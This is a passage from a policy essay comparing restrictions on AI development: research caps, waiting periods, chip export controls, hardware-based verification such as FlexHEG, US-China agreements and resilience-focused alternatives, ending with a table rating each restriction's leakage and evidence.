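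Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different kind of limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants companies to agree not to pass common thresholds until they can understand and monitor AI better. He would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but has not said where to set the first one. A fixed threshold would let followers catch up, because it does not slow them until they reach it. Perplexity may also miss some progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

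### How companies could evade them

Release delays are the easiest to check, because the public can see when a model becomes available. A research cap is harder to check, because outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has but not what each chip is doing. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that the company log every computing job and classify it as capabilities work or something else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities work. An independent auditor would check the results.

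A company could still hide research on outside computers or label it as safety work. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

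Lifland and colleagues suggest another way to deter mislabelling. In one of their options, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. Few companies would pass off valuable capabilities research as safety work if they then had to publish it. But Chinese companies could freely use any published work that did improve capabilities.

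Waiting periods are harder to check, because staff can use a forbidden model on the same chips and in the same building as a permitted one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work and that the company decides what counts as safety work. Outsiders also never saw the original date of the postponed training run, though Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check a waiting period better if they could read records of which model staff used for each job.

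Caps can also fail when they end, by releasing the compute overhang that critics of a pause warned about. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if someone suddenly reverses or evades the limit and developers can largely catch up. A research cap leaves the chips in the company's data centres, so a company that raised research from 15% back to 64% of its compute would have more than four times as much research compute almost at once. But it would have to take that capacity from paying customers, which might make it hesitate. A government could avoid the sudden jump by raising the cap in stages.

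### Agreements with those who would take over

Restrictions displace less work if the countries that would otherwise take it over accept the same limits. The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years while continuing to spread existing AI through their economies. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale because it needs leaders to set aside politics and self-interest.

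Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) proposes a less trusting approach. It argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal. The threat might work because both economies have a lot to lose, but for the same reason China can retaliate. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, and the two countries agreed to a truce the following month. Pressure alone also does not address China's objection to staying in second place, so a lasting deal would probably have to offer it something as well.

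The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, pressed countries to join by barring members from trading the chemicals with nonmembers, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Some production still moved underground. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Inspectors of an AI agreement could not rely on atmospheric measurements, because training a model leaves nothing in the air that reveals what the chips computed.

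Special hardware might provide some of the missing evidence. Gomes describes FlexHEG, a proposal to seal AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with an extra processor. The processor could prove that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of compute without revealing anything else about the model. He would start with three rules:

- Chips keep a signed record of every large training run.
- The most capable models run only on registered machines, so nobody can secretly copy them.
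- Chips check in regularly with an authority and lose some of their abilities if they fail to do so. Military or other isolated sites could renew a licence offline.

Full FlexHEG protection would mostly have to come with new chips, so old ones would remain outside the system for years. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and all new chips had the device, today's chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years. But those older chips could still train everything they can train now, and better algorithms would let them do more. The system would also need Nvidia and TSMC to cooperate, and an agreement with China would have to cover Huawei's chips.

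### The case for managed diffusion

In "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse" (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues against trying to contain AI. Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a government could eventually contain that capability only by monitoring ordinary people's computers. Toner would instead prepare for misuse during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

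Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is usually an interval between a capability's discovery and its spread. Efficiency improvements make training cheaper, so more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. But they also let the biggest spenders reach higher levels, so those spenders tend to discover new capabilities first. If they test their models and share what they find, everyone else gets a warning.

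How long the warning lasts depends on how the capability spreads. Renting chips for the secret training project described earlier would cost about $140 million. If the compute it needs halves every eight months, the cost would fall to $100,000 in about seven years, or sooner if chips also get cheaper. But people don't need to train a model if they can download one. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so for many abilities the warning may last months instead of years. It ends when the first developer with the capability publishes its model's weights, even if all the others are careful.

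In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think restrictions on who may have powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. They also doubt that developers can prevent most misuse by building safeguards into the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or a scam, but an email provider can check where the message came from and block it, whichever model wrote it.

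Resilience reduces the harm from each unit of activity wherever it takes place, so it has no leakage rate. It also protects people against developers unknown to regulators, which no domestic restriction can do. Even analysts who support export controls want more resilience. Fist and colleagues recommend speeding up work on defences and limiting intervention to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

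### When attackers have the advantage

Critics reply that defenders cannot adapt to some capabilities in time. Software is one of the easier cases, because a company that gets a powerful model early can use it to find and fix flaws. But users must then install the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later. The worm still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 health service trusts in England. If the buffer is only a few months, many hospitals and small businesses will still be vulnerable when it ends.

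Defending against biological attacks is harder still, because nobody can start developing a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker has not yet revealed. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and an international vaccine coalition hopes to reduce this to 100 days. Defenders therefore have to prepare in general ways, such as storing protective masks and improving ventilation. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen for dangerous sequences, but an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't. Some of the best defences are therefore restrictions themselves, and are also vulnerable to leakage.

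Pilz and colleagues expect governments to need defences against widely available dangerous capabilities, but they allow for intervention in the spread of particularly dangerous ones, which is a reasonable division. If defenders need two years and the buffer lasts four months, a restriction that adds another year is worthwhile even if it eventually fails, provided that defenders use the extra time. If no defence is likely to work, delay only postpones the harm, and the case for a verified international limit is much stronger.

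### How the types of restriction compare

The ratings below are judgements about restrictions as governments and companies have used or proposed them so far. Better enforcement could change several of the ratings.

| Restriction | Likely leakage | Visibility of displaced activity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Moderate to high | Partial for rented chips, low for smuggled ones | Moderate: many cases, but no agreed baseline |
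| Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory | Low at first, rising as substitutes improve | Moderate | Moderate |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Unknown | Low if companies turn to smuggled chips | Weak: in force only since November 2026 |
| Safety rules for local development | Low so far | Depends on the new location | Weak: one clear case, involving self-driving cars |
| Safety rules for market access | Low while the market is worth keeping | High for products on sale, low for internal models | Moderate, but mostly from privacy and competition law |
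| National blocks on using a model | High | Low | Moderate: Italy's ban on ChatGPT |
| Withdrawal of a model that has close rivals | High for abilities the rivals share | High for hosted rivals, low for downloaded ones | Weak: one case lasting 18 days |
| Bans on published open-weight models | High among determined users | Very low | Weak: no direct test |
| Research caps and waiting periods in one country | Low or negative while followers depend on the leader | Low for rival states and work inside companies | Weak: mostly models |
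| Longer delays before release | Low | Low, because internal use continues | Weak: mostly reasoning about distillation |
| International limits with verification | Low if all major developers take part | High at declared sites, low at hidden ones | Weak for AI, stronger for ozone-destroying chemicals |
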